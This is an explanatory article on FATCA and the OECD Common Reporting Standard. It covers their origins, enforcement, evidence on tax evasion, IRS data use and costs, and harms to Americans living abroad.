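Switzerland's choice of Model 2 kept the Swiss state out of the collection of bank data. However, the IRS could not make group requests until September 2019, when an amendment to the tax treaty came into force, according to the Swiss State Secretariat for International Finance's *FATCA agreement* (2026). The two governments had signed the amendment in 2009, after the UBS affair, but the US Senate did not approve it until July 2019. An American with an account in Zurich could therefore refuse consent for five years without the IRS learning their name through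 a group request. They could still be identified later, because group requests can go back to June 30, 2014.

The Swiss government decided in October 2014, a few months after FATCA took effect, to negotiate a change to Model 1, and it signed the new agreement in June 2024. Its main complaint by then was that Switzerland supplied data and received none, according to the Swiss Federal Department of Finance's *Federal Council initiates consultation on changing the FATCA model* (2025). In January 2026 Swiss officials expected the agreement to take effect in 2028 at the earliest, and by June they had moved the date to January 1, 2029, according to KPMG's *Switzerland* (2026).

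Meanwhile, secrecy had become a weaker argument for Model 2. The Swiss tax authority began sending account data to other countries under the CRS in 2018 and was sending it to 83 of them by 2025, according to the OECD's *Ensuring the effective implementation of the AEOI Standard* (2025). Since 2018 it has had the systems that Model 1 requires.

China agreed to Model 1 in substance in June 2014 and has still not signed, but the unsigned agreement has protected its banks for more than twelve years. Hong Kong and Macao have separate Model 2 agreements, both in force. China doesn't object to automatic exchange in general, since it sent CRS data to 81 partners in 2025. Treasury could take China off the list of jurisdictions treated as having an agreement in effect, but American payers would then have to deduct 30% from payments to some of the world's largest banks, and Treasury has shown no sign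 of wanting that.

Russia has no agreement. The United States broke off talks in March 2014 after Russia annexed Crimea. Russian banks still faced the withholding tax, so that summer, despite its open conflict with Washington, Russia passed a law that allowed them to report to the IRS if their customers consented and the banks first told the Russian authorities. Russia did join the CRS and sent data to 69 partners in 2021. The OECD has no figures for it from 2022, the year of the full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

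### From bilateral agreements to a common standard

The five European governments had promised in their 2012 statement to work with the OECD and the EU on adapting FATCA into "a common model for automatic exchange of information". A 2011 EU directive on tax cooperation pushed them in the same direction. Under it, a member state that gave a non-EU country wider cooperation could not refuse the same to another member that wanted it on mutual terms. Once France had agreed to send account data to the United States every year, for example, Poland could ask France for the same arrangement.

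The five announced in April 2013 that they would try out among themselves the kind of exchange they had agreed with the United States. In the same week Luxembourg agreed to join the EU's exchange of data on savings interest from 2015. It had long taxed foreign savers at source instead, so that it would not have to name them.

The G20 endorsed automatic exchange as the expected new standard later that month and asked the OECD to design it. The OECD released the full text on July 21, 2014, as International Tax Review reported in *OECD reveals all about new global standard*. The EU wrote the standard into its own law that December. One reason given in the directive's preamble is that members had FATCA agreements and a duty to match them inside the EU.

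Under the CRS, each financial institution reports to its own tax authority, as under Model 1. A hundred countries would have needed 4,950 bilateral agreements to exchange data with one another. Most governments instead joined a multilateral tax convention and signed one further agreement on the details of exchange. Each government then chooses its partners, and two countries exchange data only when each has accepted the other.

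The Global Forum, a body of tax authorities attached to the OECD, asked all its members except developing countries without a financial center to start exchanging information under the Common Reporting Standard by 2017 or 2018. About 100 jurisdictions committed to this in 2014. Forty-nine chose 2017, including the Cayman Islands, the British Virgin Islands and Liechtenstein. Switzerland, Singapore, Hong Kong and the Bahamas chose 2018. The United States has not adopted the standard and relies on its FATCA agreements.

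By December 2025, 116 jurisdictions had started exchanging account data and 13 more had promised to start by 2028, according to the OECD's *International community meets in New Delhi to reflect on latest advances* (2025). The exchanges in 2024 covered 171 million accounts worth almost €13 trillion. The comparable figures were 47 million accounts and €5 trillion in 2018, and 84 million accounts and €10 trillion in 2019, according to a Reuters report quoted in Tax Research UK's *Another campaign win, this time to the tune of €5 trillion* (2020).

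Not all the assets exchanged in 2018 had previously been hidden, although the Reuters report described them that way. The CRS covers honest customers as well as evaders, and many of the honest customers had declared their accounts for years. Since 2019 the number of reported accounts has doubled while their total value has risen by about a third, so the average value has fallen from about €119,000 to €76,000. Some of the growth came from new participants.

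### What the CRS changed

The OECD adopted much of FATCA's procedure for the Common Reporting Standard, from the search of old accounts to the annual report, so a bank that had already built a system for FATCA could adapt it. The two differ mainly in which account holders a bank must look for and what happens if it fails to do so.

| | FATCA | CRS |
|---|---|---|
| Whose accounts | US citizens, wherever they live, and US residents | Tax residents of partner countries, whatever their citizenship |
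| Individuals' existing accounts | Bank can ignore most accounts of $50,000 or less | No minimum, with a fuller search above $1 million |
| Existing accounts of companies and other entities | Bank can ignore accounts of $250,000 or less | Country may let banks ignore accounts of $250,000 or less |
| New accounts | Bank can ignore individuals' deposits of $50,000 or less | No minimum |
| Who receives the data | The IRS, either directly or through the bank's government | The bank's government, then the tax authority where the customer lives |
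| Penalty for a bank | Domestic penalties under Model 1, and in the last resort 30% of certain US payments | Domestic penalties only |
| Pressure on a government | Its banks face the 30% tax if it has no agreement and they don't comply on their own | Poor peer reviews, blacklists and loss of incoming data |

Suppose a French citizen who lives in Lisbon has a savings account in Luxembourg. The bank reports the account to the Luxembourg tax authority, which sends the data to Portugal. France receives nothing, because it taxes people based on residence rather than citizenship. If the saver is American instead, Portugal still receives a CRS report, and the IRS also receives a FATCA report.

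Basing the standard on residence made it acceptable to countries that would never have adopted American rules on citizenship, but it gave evaders a different way to avoid scrutiny. If a customer persuades his bank that he lives in a country with no income tax, his data goes to a tax authority that has no interest in it. FATCA is harder to escape this way because it still covers Americans who move to places like Dubai.

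The CRS also dropped most of FATCA's exemptions for low-value accounts, which made sense when only a small share of a foreign bank's customers were American. Under the CRS, a bank in Luxembourg might have more foreign customers than local ones, and if each bank could ignore small accounts, a saver could have split one large deposit among many banks to avoid reporting.

### Peer review and blacklists in place of withholding

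Under the CRS, each government has to enforce the rules on its own banks, and no participating country deducts 30% from payments to a bank that fails to report. The Global Forum checks whether governments enforce the rules. Its reviewers first read a country's laws and then examine how they work in practice, including whether anyone inspects the banks.

Governments have been better at passing laws that meet the standard than at putting them into practice. Of the 118 jurisdictions whose laws had been assessed by the end of 2025, 97% had frameworks fully or substantially in line with the standard. The first round of effectiveness reviews covered 108 jurisdictions, of which the OECD considered 68 to be on track, 19 partially compliant and 21 non-compliant. More than a third had therefore passed suitable laws without carrying them out properly, or had serious gaps in the system itself. The results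 of a second round, covering 99 jurisdictions, were due to begin appearing in 2026.

A country can also lose incoming data if it doesn't keep the data safe. The Global Forum assesses each country's safeguards before the country receives any data, and in 2025 Curaçao suspended its own exchanges while it reviewed its arrangements. Losing incoming data matters to a country with an income tax, but it doesn't threaten a tax haven. Several havens, including Bermuda and the Cayman Islands, send data and have chosen not to receive any.

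Havens face stronger pressure from blacklists. The EU published its first list of non-cooperative tax jurisdictions in December 2017, with failure to exchange account data among its criteria. EU governments can refuse tax deductions for payments to a listed place or tax those payments more heavily. Being listed may also lead banks and investors to avoid a financial center that depends on foreign business.

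Turkey shows how this pressure can work. It sent data to only one partner in 2018 and one in 2019, while the EU kept it on a watch list, but to 52 in 2020 and 86 in 2025. Trinidad and Tobago promised to begin in 2018 and appeared on the first EU blacklist, but had exchanged no data by 2025. Its economy depends far more on oil and gas than on foreign deposits, so a blacklist harms it less than it would harm the Bahamas.

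A blacklist requires a political decision about each country, which leaves room for bargaining and favoritism. FATCA's automatic tax avoids this problem only until a government has an agreement with the United States. After that, Treasury has to make a similar decision about whether to remove the country from the list of those with agreements.

### Did FATCA cause the CRS?

People who followed the negotiations linked FATCA to automatic information exchange two years before the CRS existed. The European Commission considered that cooperation on FATCA advanced automatic exchange, according to Tax Journal's *EC says cooperation FATCA advances promotion automatic information exchange*. In *FATCA* (2012), the Tax Justice Network, which campaigns against tax havens, called the joint statement progress towards automatic exchange. These judgments carry some weight because they were made before anyone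 knew the outcome.

The EU's savings scheme used automatic exchange before FATCA did, and the multilateral convention under which most CRS data is now exchanged dates from 1988. The OECD had campaigned against tax havens since the late 1990s. Any of these efforts might have led to a global standard without FATCA, especially after the financial crisis left governments short of money and voters angry with banks.

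Governments' use of that opportunity in 2009 is the best evidence that the crisis alone was not enough to bring about automatic exchange. G20 leaders met in London that April, declared that the era of banking secrecy was over and threatened havens with sanctions. Yet they demanded only exchange on request, and a haven could satisfy the OECD by signing a dozen agreements to provide it. They chose this weaker method despite the crisis, the UBS case and the Liechtenstein leak. They adopted automatic exchange four years later, when the worst of the crisis had passed and the United States had already obtained it from the largest European countries.

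A leak may have sped up the move to automatic exchange, but it did not start it, because the five governments had already written down their plan for a common model fourteen months earlier. In April 2013 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists began publishing Offshore Leaks, a series based on the records of firms that set up offshore companies. Within weeks, Luxembourg had conceded and the G20 had endorsed automatic exchange. The scandal probably made it harder for ministers to defend secrecy.

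FATCA explains less about which countries joined the CRS. American pressure gave Jersey a reason to report Americans' accounts to Washington, but not to report Argentines' accounts to Buenos Aires. Monaco and Andorra, two of the last three holdouts against exchange on request in 2008, do not appear on Treasury's list of FATCA agreements, but in 2025 they sent CRS data to 83 and 77 partners. Uruguay, Pakistan and Nigeria are also absent from the list and exchange under the CRS, while Vietnam and Honduras have FATCA agreements but did not exchange CRS data in 2025. The G20's commitments and the threat of blacklists are a more likely explanation for these cases.

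FATCA therefore seems to have been necessary for a standard of this design to arrive by 2014, but not sufficient to spread it. It overcame secrecy countries' resistance to automatic exchange with the United States, and much of the software was built to comply with it. EU law and the G20 then extended automatic exchange to other countries. This conclusion rests on the order of events and on what governments wrote at the time, and it can't be tested directly. Without FATCA, Europe might plausibly have reached a similar standard more slowly through its savings rules, though Luxembourg and Austria had delayed progress on those for years.

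### Crypto-assets and the revised standard

The CRS has a gap like the one UBS's clients used when they sold their American shares. It applies to accounts at financial institutions, so a saver could move money from a bank into Bitcoin on a trading platform that did not count as one. According to the OECD's *Bringing Tax Transparency to Crypto-Assets*, the G20 asked the Global Forum to spread a second standard, the Crypto-Asset Reporting Framework (CARF), much as it had the first. Under CARF, platforms and brokers must establish where their customers are tax residents and report each year what those customers bought, sold and transferred.

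Seventy-six jurisdictions had committed to CARF by 2026, according to the OECD's *Global Forum's tax transparency capacity building programme reaches new heights in 2025*, but none has exchanged data under it yet. Forty-eight plan to start in 2027, and platforms in the United Kingdom have been collecting the necessary data since January 1, 2026, according to Vixio's *Crypto Firms in 48 Jurisdictions Face New Tax Reporting Rules*. Another 27, including Australia, Canada and Hong Kong, expect to start in 2028, and the United States expects to start by 2029, according to *OECD tax transparency* on the crypto news site HODL FM.

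Switzerland is in the 2028 group. On November 25, 2026, its government approved 57 partners, including every EU member and the United Kingdom, as Faridi reported in *Swiss Federal Council Names 57 Partner Jurisdictions For Crypto Tax Reporting* (2026). A partner will receive data only if it requests the data and meets the OECD's standards. Under CARF, there may be no company left to report what happens to coins once a customer moves them from a platform to a private wallet. Bank reporting has this problem to a lesser extent.

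The OECD revised the CRS in 2023. The new text explicitly covers electronic money products, which people can use in place of a bank account and which some countries had treated as outside the rules. It also requires banks to report more details, so that tax authorities can use the data better and check the banks' work.

Most countries were due to write the changes into law by the end of 2025, apply them from the start of 2026 and exchange the additional data in 2027. Of 124 jurisdictions, 84 planned to meet that schedule and 40 planned to use a transition period of up to three years. By March 3, 2026, 72 had signed the necessary addendum to the multilateral agreement, according to Regfollower (2026), a regulatory news service.

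Real estate is the next large asset outside the system, so someone who empties a reportable account to buy an apartment abroad can largely avoid reporting under both FATCA and the CRS. In December 2025, 26 jurisdictions agreed to exchange data on foreign property holdings, sales and income, according to Accounting Times' *OECD welcomes international agreement to boost offshore real estate transparency* (2025). About the same number have joined the CRS since its first hundred or so members signed up in 2014.

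## The case that FATCA and its successor reduced tax evasion

FATCA's defenders argue that a tax authority usually collects more tax when it receives reports on foreign accounts, because people are less likely to hide income they know someone else has reported. In *The Offshore World According to FATCA*, Johannesen, Reck and colleagues (2023) describe reporting by employers and banks as a key way to limit evasion and note that developed economies rely heavily on it.

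Defenders also argue that gentler methods, such as exchange on request and the QI program, had failed. On the day FATCA became law, Senator Carl Levin, who chaired the subcommittee that had investigated UBS, called it "a major new and positive development" in the effort to stop offshore banks from using secrecy laws to help Americans evade tax (Congressional Record, 2010). He again put the yearly loss from offshore abuse at $100 billion.

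The official forecast was much lower. The Joint Committee on Taxation, which estimates the cost of tax bills for Congress, expected FATCA to raise $343 million in fiscal year 2010, rising to $1.05 billion in 2020, for a total of $8.7 billion. The House Ways and Means Committee described this as tax that Americans would otherwise evade. The 2020 figure is about 1% of Levin's $100 billion, and less than 3% of the $40 billion to $70 billion that his subcommittee had attributed to individuals. FATCA could therefore have met its forecast and left nearly all of the estimated evasion in place.

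### Disclosures before banks began reporting

The best evidence on how Americans respond when they fear their foreign accounts will be exposed comes from the years before banks sent their first FATCA reports in 2015. Americans with more than $10,000 in foreign accounts must file a yearly Report of Foreign Bank and Financial Accounts, or FBAR. *Taxing Hidden Wealth* (Johannesen, Langetieg and colleagues, 2019) combined these filings with income tax returns to study the crackdown that began with the UBS case.

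About 40,000 US residents a year filed their first FBAR from 2005 to 2008, and about 90,000 did so in 2009. Only about 15,000 of the new filers joined the IRS's voluntary disclosure program, which suggests that many others simply began reporting an old account and hoped nobody would ask about earlier years.

Some of the new filers must have just opened a foreign account for ordinary reasons, but the pattern of filings suggests that many had not. First filings for accounts in the Cayman Islands rose from about 300 to 4,500 in a year. The increase was larger for accounts above $1 million than for small ones, and Americans living abroad, who need foreign accounts for everyday life, showed no comparable increase.

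To check whether the new filers also declared more income, the researchers then compared them with people who had reported the same number of foreign accounts every year. The new filers' investment income rose when they first filed, while their other income did not. US banks' reports on the same people showed no matching increase, so the extra income must have come from abroad. The researchers estimate that the crackdown led about 50,000 people to disclose accounts worth $100 billion and to pay an extra $600 million to $1.2 billion in tax each year.

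This supports the defenders' view that people declare more when they expect to be caught. It is weaker evidence for FATCA itself, because the UBS case, new treaties and the offer of reduced penalties all came at about the same time. Congress began to consider FATCA in October 2009, so the prospect of the law may have contributed too. The crackdown brought in about as much each year as the Joint Committee expected from FATCA, but FATCA's supporters can't credit the same revenue to both. The crackdown also reached only about a tenth of the roughly $1 trillion that US households were thought to hold offshore.

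### Money that left the havens

Americans who hide money abroad often still want to own American shares. If a woman in Chicago moves $1 million to a Cayman company and the company buys shares in New York, US statistics record a Cayman investor. Economists call this practice "round-tripping". If FATCA made it riskier, investment from tax havens into the United States should have fallen.

de Simone, Lester and Markle (2019), in *Transparency and Tax Evasion*, compared this investment before and after FATCA took effect and found that it fell by an average of $7.8 billion to $15.3 billion. The higher figure is a drop of 21% between 2012 and 2015, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business. The researchers also found that total investment from financial accounts in havens, to all destinations, fell by $56.6 billion to $78 billion.

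These statistics cover whole countries, so they can't show who withdrew the money or whether the owner then paid tax. The researchers estimated that the money could produce $1.6 billion to $3.3 billion in US tax a year if its owners brought it home and declared the income. They acknowledged that the gain would be smaller if the owners moved the money elsewhere, and they found signs of increased investment in real estate and art, which FATCA doesn't cover.

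Studies of the CRS have found a similar movement of money. In *Cross border tax evasion after the common reporting standard*, Casi, Spengel and Stage (2020) used international banking statistics for 2014 to 2017 to compare foreigners' deposits in havens with those in other countries, where the CRS should have had little effect. They estimate that the CRS reduced foreigners' deposits in havens by 11.5%. Because the first countries exchanged data only in 2017, this estimate mostly reflects how depositors acted in anticipation of the exchanges. O'Reilly, Parra Ramírez and Stemmer also found a decline in offshore deposits in a study for the OECD.

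A fall in deposits is a poor measure of tax collected. Suppose a German dentist has €1 million of undeclared savings in Jersey. If he brings the money home and declares it, Jersey's deposits fall by €1 million and Germany collects more tax. If he buys an apartment in London or moves the savings to the United States, which has not joined the CRS, Jersey's deposits fall by the same amount, but Germany may collect nothing extra. And if he leaves the money in Jersey but starts to declare the interest, Germany collects more tax while Jersey's deposits don't change. A deposit study can therefore overstate the effect on evasion or miss part of it.

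There is evidence that some people took these other routes. About $45 billion, or about 9% of the money that left tax havens between 2013 and 2016, went into British real estate, according to *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency* (Parrinello, 2026), a review of the CRS's first decade for the research group EU Tax Observatory. Casi and colleagues found that the United States had become an attractive place for cross-border deposits.

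Other evaders could leave their money where it was and change the country of residence their bank had on record. Some countries sell citizenship, in a few cases for as little as $100,000, and a new passport can help a customer persuade a bank that he lives in the country that issued it. Langenmayr and Zyska, whose work Parrinello summarizes, found that haven deposits recorded as coming from countries with such schemes rose by about 50% after the schemes began. Those countries' existing residents are unlikely to have suddenly had so much more money to put offshore.

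How people respond also depends on whether they expect the haven to enforce the rules. Alstadsæter, Casi, Miethe and Stage found in 2023 that strong enforcement increased the return of money by up to 73%, and that people did not respond where enforcement was weak. The Global Forum's reviews have had uneven results, so the standard probably deters evasion in some places and does very little in others.

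### Evidence from Danish tax returns

Denmark provides the best test so far because researchers there could compare foreign banks' reports with what taxpayers declared. In *The Compliance Effects of Automatic Information Exchange*, Boas, Johannesen and colleagues (2024) matched all 300,000 reports Denmark had received to records of income, wealth and international transfers for about 5 million adults.

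From 2013, when the G20 endorsed automatic exchange, Danes' transfers home from their own haven accounts rose compared with other transfers from havens, such as payments from businesses. For every krone they brought back, the wealth on their tax returns rose by a krone, and their taxable investment income and tax bills rose too. Moving money they had already declared would not have changed those figures in this way.

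Other Danes kept their foreign accounts and started to declare the income. The number who did so roughly tripled when exchange began in 2016 and 2017. Denmark's partners joined at different times, and the increase for each group of taxpayers came in the first year the relevant country sent data. Some people also began to declare after the tax authority wrote to say it had received a report about them. Most of them had little foreign income, so the effect on revenue was modest.

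The researchers also ran an audit experiment with the tax authority. They identified taxpayers whose foreign banks had reported at least DKK 5,000 (less than $1,000) more in interest and dividends than the taxpayers had declared, and the authority audited 500 of them, chosen at random. The researchers used the results to estimate how much evasion the authority could detect by auditing everyone with a similar mismatch.

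Adding these effects together, they estimate that automatic exchange closed about two thirds of Denmark's offshore tax gap, the tax that Danes owed on offshore wealth but did not pay. Most of the reduction came from money returning to Denmark. The full paper, *Taxing Capital in a Globalized World* (Boas, Johannesen and colleagues, 2024), puts the figure at about 70% and concludes that tax evasion is not inevitable in a globalized world.

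I would expect most countries to do worse.

The Danish estimate includes evasion that audits could uncover, so a tax authority that does not read the reports it receives will gain less. Boas and colleagues warn that developing countries in particular may lack the staff and systems to use the data. Even in Denmark, reporting from abroad remains less effective than reporting by domestic banks and employers.

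### Wealth that the reports miss

Total offshore wealth did not shrink after the CRS began, according to Parrinello. Haven deposits fell, but they are only one part of offshore wealth. Tax authorities can now see more of this wealth. Before the reforms, owners failed to declare more than 90% of it. But the wealth that havens report under the CRS is still about 40% lower than independent estimates of what foreigners own there. The comparison is preliminary, and part of the gap could be measurement error because estimates of hidden wealth are uncertain.

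Companies probably explain much of the rest. In data from 16 countries, companies and other entities held only 3% of reported accounts but 48% of the wealth. Tax authorities could match 82% to 96% of individuals' accounts to a taxpayer, but in Denmark and Great Britain they could find the true owners of only 60% of the "passive" entities, which mainly hold investments.

About half of the entities' wealth belonged to "active" companies, whose owners a bank doesn't have to report. A company is active if passive investments make up less than half of its assets and produce less than half of its income. The company declares its own type and the bank checks the answer against what it knows, but a bank that wants to keep the customer has little reason to check carefully.

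An owner can also have the company classed as a financial institution under the CRS, which is fairly easy if an outside manager handles some of its investments. The bank then stops reporting the account, because the company has to report on its own owners. Bomare and Collin (2025) studied leaked records from a bank in the Isle of Man and found that the bank did not have to report 81% of the wealth it held for residents of CRS countries. Funds, trust companies and wealth managers had to report it instead, and the clients controlled some of these. One bank may not be typical, but the rules that allowed this apply throughout the CRS.

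Americans have used a similar method under FATCA. The Daily Upside's *Ultra-Rich Americans Seek Refuge in Offshore Accounts* describes a Senate Finance Committee report on people who registered shell companies with the IRS to avoid disclosure. Parrinello recommends making banks report every account they maintain, so that governments would have far fewer institutions to supervise.

### What FATCA could be worth

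FATCA gave the IRS its first broad view of Americans' foreign accounts. A study of the FATCA reports by Johannesen and colleagues found that foreign institutions reported about 4.6 million accounts for 2018, holding $4 trillion, almost half of it in tax havens. Among the 0.01% of taxpayers with the highest incomes, more than 60% had a foreign account, either directly or through a partnership or similar business.

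Much of this money was probably never hidden. Partnerships, mostly in finance, held 1.4% of the accounts but 32% of the wealth. Many hedge funds with American investors operate from the Cayman Islands, and the partnerships already report to the IRS how much income each partner receives. The typical account was small, held outside the tax havens, and belonged to an individual, perhaps often an immigrant or an American living abroad.

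The researchers did not measure how much extra tax FATCA produced, but they showed how to calculate it. The answer is the wealth in havens, multiplied by its yearly taxable return, the tax rate, and the increase in the share of that income that people declare. Americans had $1.9 trillion in havens, which at a return of 5% to 7% would produce $95 billion to $133 billion of income a year. The result then depends on two assumptions:

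| Average tax rate | Increase in share of income declared | Extra tax per year |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 5 percentage points | $0.7 billion to $1 billion |
| 25% | 35 percentage points | $8 billion to $12 billion |
| 25% | 90 percentage points | $21 billion to $30 billion |

The researchers don't say which row is most realistic. The lowest is close to the Joint Committee's forecast, so taxpayers would need to become only slightly more honest for FATCA to meet the forecast. The highest assumes that Americans had declared almost none of this income before, which seems unlikely because so much of it went through partnerships that were already reporting to the IRS.

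### What the IRS did with the data

By the end of the forecast period in 2020, the IRS had spent $574 million on FATCA and could not say how much tax the bank reports had brought in. TIGTA's *Additional Actions Are Needed to Address Non-Filing and Non-Reporting Compliance* (2022) lists the increase in compliance from the reports as "unknown".

To use a report, the IRS has to match it to a tax return, normally through the customer's taxpayer number. Only 44% of the 34 million reports for 2016 to 2019 contained a valid number. GAO's *Foreign Asset Reporting* (2019) had already identified missing and incorrect numbers as one reason the IRS struggled to match the data.

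The agreements with foreign governments contributed to this problem. Johannesen and colleagues found that 99.4% of the accounts without a number in 2018 came from Model 1 countries, which sent about 87% of all reports. The IRS had told banks there that it would not treat a missing number on an old account as serious non-compliance before 2020. Tax havens, which FATCA was meant to open up, now supply some of its most usable data by one measure. The researchers could not identify the owners of 12% of the wealth in havens, compared with 62% elsewhere.

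FATCA also requires taxpayers to list their larger foreign assets on Form 8938, with a penalty of $10,000 for failing to file and up to $60,000 if they ignore the IRS's warnings. In IRS data, more than 330,000 people with foreign accounts over $50,000 appeared not to have filed the form between 2016 and 2019. At $10,000 each, their penalties would have totaled $3.3 billion, although some had a good excuse or were counted because of errors in the data. The IRS imposed just over 900 FATCA penalties for those years, worth almost $14 million, according to Tax Notes.

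TIGTA's audit report *The IRS Has Not Successfully Addressed the Highest Balance Foreign Account Tax* (2026) covers an IRS campaign that flagged 1,609 people with very large foreign balances for 2019 to 2021. IRS staff removed 447 because of faulty data and found that 757 had reported the account on another form. The remaining 405 appeared to have broken the rules.

The IRS referred 164 of the 405 people for possible examination but examined only 12, citing limited resources. Most of those examinations led to no change, but five people had to pay a total of $39.7 million in extra tax. At that average of $3.3 million per examination, examining the other 152 people would have raised about $500 million, though the IRS may have started with the strongest cases, and one large bill could account for most of the total. The 241 people who were not referred received letters, and 34 of them amended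 their returns, adding almost $1.4 million in tax.

The 405 people's reported balances abroad totaled nearly $6.2 trillion, but three people accounted for nearly $6 trillion of that. Those three balances are almost certainly wrong, because together they exceed what banks reported for all Americans in 2018. The IRS had previously told TIGTA that the banks' reports contained misplaced decimal points and currency errors, which may have inflated some of the other balances too.

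The IRS rejected TIGTA's proposal to measure FATCA's effect more fully. It argues that FATCA deters evasion and, like other third-party reports, supplies data to the whole agency. The argument is reasonable in principle, since reports from domestic banks work in much the same way, but IRS officials could not give TIGTA figures to support it. Deterrence also depends on people believing that the IRS will use the data it receives, and the division in charge of FATCA lost 742 revenue agents in fiscal year 2025.

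The withholding tax has brought in more money than the penalties. Payers withheld $138 million from non-participating institutions in 2014, $536 million in 2018, and more than $4 billion in total from 2014 to 2022. By September 2021, the IRS had also removed 1,166 institutions, about 0.3% of those registered, from FATCA for failing to certify their compliance. These figures show that the US carried out its threats, but the money came from foreign institutions, so it is weak evidence of whether Americans declared more income.

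### What it cost

The IRS had spent almost $683 million on FATCA by the end of fiscal year 2024, or about $46 million a year since 2010. Even the lowest of Johannesen and colleagues' illustrative figures, $700 million in extra tax a year, would cover that total in one year. The IRS's costs are therefore a weak argument against the law unless it had almost no effect on taxpayers' honesty.

The costs to banks matter more but are much harder to establish. Published estimates tend to rely on anecdotes, data from single countries or rough calculations, and none is a sound basis for a worldwide total. By March 2021 about 380,000 institutions had registered, but only a quarter had ever filed a FATCA report. The others may have had no American customers to report, but many still had to check their customers to find out.

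A simple calculation shows why the missing figure matters. About 45,000 institutions filed reports for 2018. If each spent an average of $20,000 a year on FATCA, a modest figure chosen for illustration, the total would be $900 million, nearly as much as the $958 million the Joint Committee expected the law to raise that year. Foreign banks and their customers would pay most of that cost, while the US Treasury would receive the revenue.

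## The case that FATCA harms ordinary people and overrides foreign law

Critics of FATCA say it treats ordinary residents of other countries as suspected tax evaders. A nurse in Ghent may use her local bank exactly as her neighbors do, but because she was born in Boston, the bank's report on her account reaches the IRS even if nobody suspects her of wrongdoing.

The critics also object to making foreign banks and governments collect the data. The libertarian magazine Reason (2013) complained that the law "turns foreign financial institutions into tax-collectors" for the United States. The intergovernmental agreements then brought in foreign governments, so Belgian officials now collect the nurse's data under a Belgian law that exists because the United States threatened Belgian banks. In the critics' view, Belgium changed its privacy rules to suit a foreign tax authority.

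### One accidental American

Court documents in Belgium refer to one such person only as JC. He was born in the United States, which made him a citizen, and says he has no other real tie to the country, according to PPC Land's *CJEU takes on FATCA* (2026). Belgium signed its FATCA agreement in April 2014 and passed a law on bank reporting in December 2015. In 2020 JC's bank asked him to complete a US tax form.

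People in his position have no easy way to answer. If they sign as Americans, they need a US taxpayer number, which many of them have never had, and they acknowledge a duty to file US tax returns. If they sign as foreigners, they normally have to prove that they have lost their citizenship. In 2020 the certificate for this cost $2,350 and required two interviews with a US consular officer. If they don't answer, Belgian law lets the bank report them without their consent.

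JC disputed the legality of the request. In December 2020, he and the Accidental Americans Association of Belgium complained to the Belgian Data Protection Authority. The Belgian government rejected their demands in October 2021, and the dispute is now before the European Union's highest court.

### Why banks turn Americans away

Many banks refused American customers, including some who lived in the same country as the bank, though FATCA doesn't tell them to. The Local calls this a massive unintended side effect of the law.

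Banks turn Americans away largely because they cost more to serve than local customers and often bring in no more money. Suppose, with invented figures, that a bank earns €150 a year from an ordinary customer. Reporting on Americans costs it €60,000 a year for software and specialist staff, plus €50 for each American. With 300 American customers, the bank loses €30,000 a year on them, and it needs 600 to break even. A private bank with the same costs that earns €10,000 a year from each client needs only seven. A rich American may therefore find a bank more easily than an American schoolteacher does, although Congress was mainly worried about the rich.

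Refusing Americans saves a bank less than this suggests. It still has to register, and it has to search its old accounts and ask new customers about their status to know whom to refuse. It avoids the follow-up, the yearly reports and the risk of a mistake. A cautious compliance department may care most about the risk, since it gets the blame for a bad report and no credit for keeping a small account.

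Other rules also make Americans unattractive customers, particularly for investments. Davenport (2026), in *Why is it so difficult for Americans to invest in France?*, describes the trouble they have buying *assurance vie*, a life insurance policy that French households commonly use for saving. FATCA reporting is one obstacle, and differences between French and US tax rules are another. So even if Congress repealed FATCA, a French bank might still hesitate to sell such a policy to an American.

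EU law gives people of any nationality who live legally in the EU the right to a basic payment account, so an American in Brussels should be able to receive a salary and pay rent. The right doesn't cover mortgages or investment accounts, which many of the complaints are about.

### How common refusals are

There is plenty of evidence that financial firms turn away Americans abroad, but little on how often. In October 2023 the US State Department proposed to reduce the fee for giving up citizenship and invited comments for 30 days. *Schedule of Fees for Consular Services* (2026) reports that it received 910. About 880 complained about US taxation of citizens abroad or the cost of complying with it, and many reported paying tax preparers hundreds or thousands of dollars a year, even when they might owe no US tax. Commenters also said FATCA had made it hard to open a bank account, get a mortgage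 or buy investment funds.

Most of the comments drew on templates from campaign groups, including the Association of Accidental Americans and Democrats Abroad, the Democratic Party's overseas arm. People who had no trouble with their bank had little reason to write. The comments therefore show what kinds of problems people have, but not how common they are among Americans abroad. The department described the evidence of tax-related difficulties as anecdotal, though "not insignificant".

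Surveys have a similar weakness. Amanda Klekowski von Koppenfels of the University of Kent surveyed 1,546 Americans abroad and found that 31% had actively thought about renouncing their citizenship and 3% were in the process of doing so, mainly because of the burden of financial reporting (Reason, 2015). But at least 4.4 million Americans live abroad, so 3% would be more than 130,000 people, while the US government listed about 4,300 who gave up citizenship in 2015. Renouncing can take a long time, but probably not long enough to explain that gap, so the survey seems to have attracted unusually unhappy people.

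A better estimate would require a random sample of Americans abroad, including those who have never had a problem. Such a sample is hard to draw because no complete list of them exists, and accidental Americans may not think of themselves as American. Banks know how many applicants they turn away, but they have little reason to publish that number.

The US government has acknowledged the problem but has not measured it. In 2019 GAO asked the Treasury, the State Department and the Social Security Administration to formally coordinate their work on the difficulties FATCA causes for Americans abroad, and it later concluded that they had. The 2023 comments suggest that this coordination had done little to help the people affected.

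### Renunciations of citizenship

Critics often point to the growing number of Americans who give up their citizenship. Tax Foundation's *More Americans Than Ever Are Renouncing Their Citizenship* argues that there is a good case that FATCA led many of them to do it. The IRS publishes the names every quarter, which gives these totals:

| Year | Names listed | Events that may have mattered |
|---|---|---|
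| 2008 | 231 | UBS investigation |
| 2009 | 743 | UBS settlement; Congress begins to consider FATCA |
| 2010 | 1,534 | FATCA becomes law; first renunciation fee, $450 |
| 2011 | 1,781 | |
| 2012 | 932 | |
| 2013 | 3,000 | |
| 2014 | 3,415 | Banks start FATCA checks; fee rises to $2,350 |
| 2015 | 4,279 | Banks send their first reports |
| 2016 | 5,410 | |
| 2017 | 5,132 | |
| 2018 | 3,974 | |
| 2019 | 2,071 | |
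| 2020 | 6,705 | Pandemic |
| 2021 | 2,426 | Pandemic |
| 2022 | 3,816 | |
| 2023 | 3,260 | |
| 2024 | 4,820 | |
| 2025 | 4,889 | |
| 2026, to September | 4,574 | Fee returns to $450 in April |

The IRS's list of people who give up US citizenship is unreliable for any single year. In 2012 the number of names on it fell by almost half, but the FBI added 4,652 entries to its own record, which it keeps because people who renounce may not buy guns. About 2,900 of those entries came from a backlog, but the rest were still many more than the IRS listed.

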